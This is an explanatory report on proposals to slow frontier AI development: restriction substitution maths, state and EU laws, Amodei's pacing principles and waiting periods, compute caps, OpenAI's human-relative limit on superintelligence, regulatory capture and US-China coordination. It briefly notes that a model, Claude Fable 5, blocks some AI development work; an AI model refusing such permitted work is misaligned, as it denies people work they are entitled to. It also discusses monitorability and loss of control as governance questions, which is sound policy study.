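Here m is the fraction of blocked requests that move to another model, and r is that model's success rate divided by the restricted model's. If 80% of blocked requests move to a model that is 90% as successful, only 28% of the restriction's effect remains. If the other model is only 20% as successful, 84% remains. Restrictions on a new and dangerous skill can therefore work well at first and then weaken as open models catch up. If open models lag by four months, defenders would have only about that long to prepare.

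Restrictions on using a model for AI research slow other developers only if they have no good substitute. Claude Fable 5, for example, blocks some AI development work. If rival companies offer similar models without the block, developers will use those instead, and what they pay will help fund the rivals' next models.

Alignment requirements that make a model more reliable help its developer keep customers. A business that trusts an agent's reports has a reason to stay with it, even if a cheaper model has the same skills. Competition therefore creates more pressure to weaken refusals, waiting periods and access limits than to weaken honesty and attention to instructions, at least where customers can tell which models are reliable.

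## Laws and coordinated limits on the pace of development

A law that makes every leading developer wait removes the disadvantage of waiting alone. In the earlier example with two developers, each gains 1 more by continuing, whatever its rival does. A fine of more than 1 for continuing reverses this, so both wait and each gets 3 instead of 0. But a developer outside the law's reach can keep going and catch up with those that obey.

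Companies would find it hard to set up such a rule by themselves. OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*). One careless company could therefore lower standards at others. An agreement between competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law. Amodei says the US government would have to grant an exemption before the companies could negotiate, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

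### What current rules can do

State laws in California, New York and Illinois rely mainly on disclosure and audits, while the European Union can also restrict sales. None of the rules in the table lets a government stop a training run.

| Rule | Date | Main demands | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; report serious incidents | None; fines for violations |
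| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | None; fines for violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks; report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | None; voluntary |

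California's law covers developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and it imposes its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. The penalty for a violation is at most $1 million, far less than the billions that a six-week delay might cost Anthropic. The law affects the pace of development mostly indirectly, by giving employees, customers and investors information they can act on.

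Companies may also write their disclosures mainly to satisfy the law. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. He thinks a company could game a required risk report fairly easily, but he values the reports developers have published because they often contain embarrassing or alarming information.

The EU's rules have more force. A developer that uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model must normally assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The code of practice that accompanies the AI Act includes loss of control among these, so the rules cover alignment as well as misuse. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A company could therefore train a model that it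 isn't allowed to sell in Europe, though losing that market might make training it less worthwhile.

The best-known European launch delays had little to do with alignment. Google released its Bard chatbot in the EU in July 2023, about two months later than in most other countries, after Ireland's privacy regulator raised questions. Apple Intelligence reached iPhones in the EU about five months later than in the United States, a delay Apple blamed on a competition law. At 15 index points a year, a two-month delay would leave European users 2.5 points behind but would not change what the company had built.

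In April 2023 Italy's privacy regulator made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. More people in Italy also began using tools that get around such blocks. All these cases came before August 2026, so they are a poor guide to how the Commission will use its new powers.

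In the United States, Amodei wants stronger rules than the White House accord, which is not legally binding. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he asked for mandatory testing covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He said President Trump's executive order on AI should go further.

### Amodei's five principles

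In November Amodei expanded this request into five principles for federal legislation. The principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

- **Risk assessment.** A company would have to assess alignment, monitoring and security risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents. This need not cause much delay if the company does the assessment while it prepares the run.
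- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test each model. The government could block its release, its internal use or the training itself, which none of the rules in the table allows. A blocked run would delay the developer's later models as well.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host them, much as banks host supervisors. They would cause little delay themselves, but would make it harder to evade the other rules.
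- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A developer would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, which would slow the rate of growth.
- **Pacing the frontier.** The government would block training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Growth would then depend on the pace of safety research.

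Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum that states can add to. He also says, as quoted by thezvi, that compliance should not protect a company from liability. A developer that passed every test could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness, so it would have a reason to take precautions that the tests don't cover.

Amodei rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. He also thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that worry him now. In his September essay, he argued that researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the danger.

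### The 60-to-90-day wait

Banning self-improvement outright is difficult because developers have used AI for years to write code for filtering data and to speed up calculations on their chips. Amodei's waiting period would keep a significantly more capable model out of all these uses for a time, so no one would have to decide which of them are dangerous. People could study the model during the wait, which a government agency could extend. Someone would still have to separate capability research from safety work, which is exempt.

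The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, has modelled the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median delays and says the uncertainty is high.

| Wait for each new model | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

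The figures for white-collar work are close to the four to six months calculated earlier, which assumed a 60-to-90-day wait for each of four generations, with research continuing at half speed during each wait. The two calculations use different assumptions, so their agreement is only mildly reassuring.

For the longer wait, AI Futures assumed that the rule would start in January 2027 and cover every improvement, however small. A law limited to "significantly" more capable models might achieve less. If a gain of 7.5 index points triggered the wait, a developer could train five models in a row that each gain 1.5 points, and use each one immediately. A regulator could prevent this by comparing every new model with the last one that had completed a wait.

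Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Amodei calls the six weeks "very substantial". Both can be right, because the delay may affect which company has the best model for a while but hardly changes when AI can automate research if Anthropic's other research continues.

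Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers even the longer wait too short. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". The modelled delays support him, since progress could still speed up after a few months' wait. The wait does at least act on what seems to be the main cause of the acceleration, AI doing AI research. According to Freedom Bunker, METR estimated that this accounted for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up.

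### Safety thresholds or caps on research compute

A law could also slow frontier AI development by limiting how much computing power companies use for capability research. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei discusses this option but prefers safety thresholds, which an agency would set.

A threshold rewards investment in safety, but it depends on the ability to measure safety. If tests overrate a developer's safeguards by 5 points, the regulator will approve models that are 5 points too capable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of AI Futures argue that nobody can yet reliably judge a model's future dangers. Common Dreams quotes their warning that companies could "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

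AI Futures prefers a cap on compute, which does not require anyone to judge how safe a model is. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how it could work. Each company would record every computing job in a database, including the processor time, the kind of work, the user, the model and the data. Auditors would use the records to calculate what share of compute went to capability research. In one example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

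That cut would leave capability research with less than a third of its former compute. If progress depended only on compute, the formula used earlier for overheads gives the delay:

delay = ln(66/20) / ln(5) ≈ 0.74 years

The delay is about nine months if a company's total compute grows fivefold a year, or ten months if it grows fourfold. It would be longer if running fewer experiments also slowed the discovery of better algorithms. But if the cap stayed at 20%, compute for capability research would go back to growing as fast as total compute, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to keep slowing growth.

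Companies would have a strong reason to cheat, for instance by recording capability research as safety work. Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their scheme could not withstand this pressure, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6%. The same records could help enforce a waiting period, because they would show which model each job had used.

A cap slows harmless capability research along with the dangerous kind. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, suggests combining the two approaches. The government would define the point at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, it would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI. The plan is meant for use only if slowing down becomes necessary, and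 Fist, Khan and colleagues are not certain that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to carry it out. He expects governments to try it anyway and fears they will adopt a flawed version if nobody has worked out a better one by then.

### OpenAI's limit relative to human ability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a different proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Its two principles are that developers should limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability, and that they should show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and as people become more capable.

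The threshold principle is a gate much like Amodei's. The limit relative to people goes further, because it would apply even to a perfectly aligned system. Altman and Brockman argue that people may be unable to control something they can't understand, however good its intentions. One can add the limit to the earlier formula for a gate:

usable capability = min(B, S, H + m)

If alignment research succeeded completely, developers could show that everything they were able to build was safe, but a cap set at a permitted margin above human ability would still limit AI capabilities. Growth would then depend on how fast society chose to raise that margin.

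NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that monitorability and alignment will limit progress "in the immediate term". OpenAI wants monitorability to be the main condition for passing the first threshold. GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, so a strict version of this condition could affect OpenAI's own next models. The condition would also favour designs whose reasoning people can read. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's proposal builds on an essay of 22 November in which Pachocki asked developers to agree on how much monitoring must improve before each threshold.

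To measure capability, OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = 1 / (average probability the model gave to each correct token)

The average here is a geometric mean. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4, so lower is better. OpenAI has decided to publish its progress on this measure, although competitors could learn from it.

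One weakness of perplexity as a basis for a common limit is that laboratories calculate it differently, as Pachocki acknowledges, according to UA.News. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/16, for a perplexity of 16. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, for a perplexity of 4, even though both models give the whole word the same probability. To compare models, developers would need to use the same text and measure predictions per letter or per byte.

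Another problem is that perplexity mostly measures what a model learned in pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Perplexity also doesn't provide a natural comparison with people. In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even a fairly small version of GPT-3, which was far from superintelligent. Comparisons between models and people would therefore have to rely mostly on the other tests.

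OpenAI does not explain who would enforce the limit. UA.News considers this the main difference from Amodei's plan, which gives powers to government agencies and licensed auditors. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would set a much stricter limit. Common Dreams reports that it would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced development until comprehensive federal rules were in place.

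### Capture and misuse of power

Some critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition, an outcome known as regulatory capture. David Sacks, who has advised the White House on AI, accused Anthropic of this in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's plan on similar grounds. According to Freedom Bunker, he thinks the incumbents would write rules suited to companies with large legal teams, which would keep others out. Another critic suggested that Anthropic wanted the law to make competitors wait while Anthropic caught up.

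A rule that covered only frontier models would not burden most small companies, but it could make the frontier harder for one of them to reach. A waiting period that applied only to models better than any other company's would delay the leader but not its followers. If it instead applied whenever a company greatly improved on its own last model, followers would have to wait too.

The laws companies lobby for are better evidence of their aims than the essays they publish. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but says Anthropic has supported only one federal bill. Common Dreams reports that the bill, an industry draft, would have overridden some state AI laws and let the government block models only when they posed imminent catastrophic harm. The draft leaked in October, and UA.News reports that one of Anthropic's top lobbyists then promised to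 revise it. Bullock says he will change his mind if Anthropic now works for a strong bill.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of OpenAI's earlier framework for federal rules, published in June. OpenAI described in detail how federal law would override state law, the paper finds, but left the measurement methods, the thresholds and the organizations that would assess models largely undefined. If Congress enacted the detailed parts first, developers could lose their existing state obligations before any new ones worked.

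The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that this is regulatory capture. According to UA.News, he argues that capture usually happens slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is public and many voters distrust the industry. His argument is stronger for the text of a law than for its later enforcement, when the public may no longer be paying attention.

Le Pogam also objects that Amodei says a lot about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could shut it down. An official could block a model for political reasons, or favour one company over another. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, though, to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland thinks disputes over judgement are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but would rather accept them than leave the decision to the companies. Fist and colleagues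 would avoid creating any regulator that is likely to be misused, including one that concentrates power in a few companies.

### China and an international agreement

American rules would not bind Chinese developers, so the United States could lose its lead by slowing down. President Trump has made this objection. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him saying that the US is ahead and that he wants "to keep it that way".

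In the earlier calculations, a 90-day wait for each generation cuts growth from 15 points a year to 12 if work continues at half speed during the wait, or to 10 if it stops. A Chinese developer that was six months, or 7.5 points, behind and kept growing at 15 points a year would catch up after two and a half years in the first case and 18 months in the second. Catching up would take longer if Chinese developers depend partly on copying American advances. It could happen sooner if their models also began to speed up their research and no wait applied to them.

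Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. Some measures show a smaller gap. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and it came within 0.6 points of that model on one index.

The short US lead is also central to AI Futures' disagreement with Amodei. If the United States slows down alone, it can gain at most the length of its lead before a competitor catches up. AI Futures thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, and that an agreement with China is therefore probably necessary. Even the extra one or two years that Amodei hoped for in September would use up the whole lead, by his own estimate of its length.

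Part of Amodei's answer is to lengthen the American lead over China through tighter export controls on the chips and equipment that China needs, and he supports three bills on the subject. Thezvi agrees with the bills and thinks the lead is already larger than Amodei believes, especially if Chinese companies would struggle to advance the frontier by themselves. Amodei also wants to negotiate with China, and listed global coordination as the last step of his September plan. According to Infobae, he compared a limit on self-improvement to the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and described it as only just possible.

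AI Futures would reverse this order. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to reach an agreement. If China refused and seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind. China could use the pause to catch up and then have less reason to agree. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes the group's preferred outcome, in which both countries pause frontier research for a couple of years, with measures against cheating. The article compares this outcome to a fairy tale because it requires world leaders to set aside politics and self-interest.

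The American and Chinese governments have agreed on much less. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, they arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents and planned further talks. A hotline could help to contain an accident that crosses borders, but it does not limit what either country trains. Earlier that month, according to TechRadar, China's government had dismissed the American companies' calls to slow down as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Amodei's essay had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, which was unlikely to help persuade Beijing.

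Each country would also need a way to check that the other was obeying any limit on training. Neither would accept a cap on research compute if it could not tell whether the other was hiding data centres or misreporting what they were used for. Fist and colleagues recommend developing the technology for these checks now, so that it is available if the two governments want an agreement.
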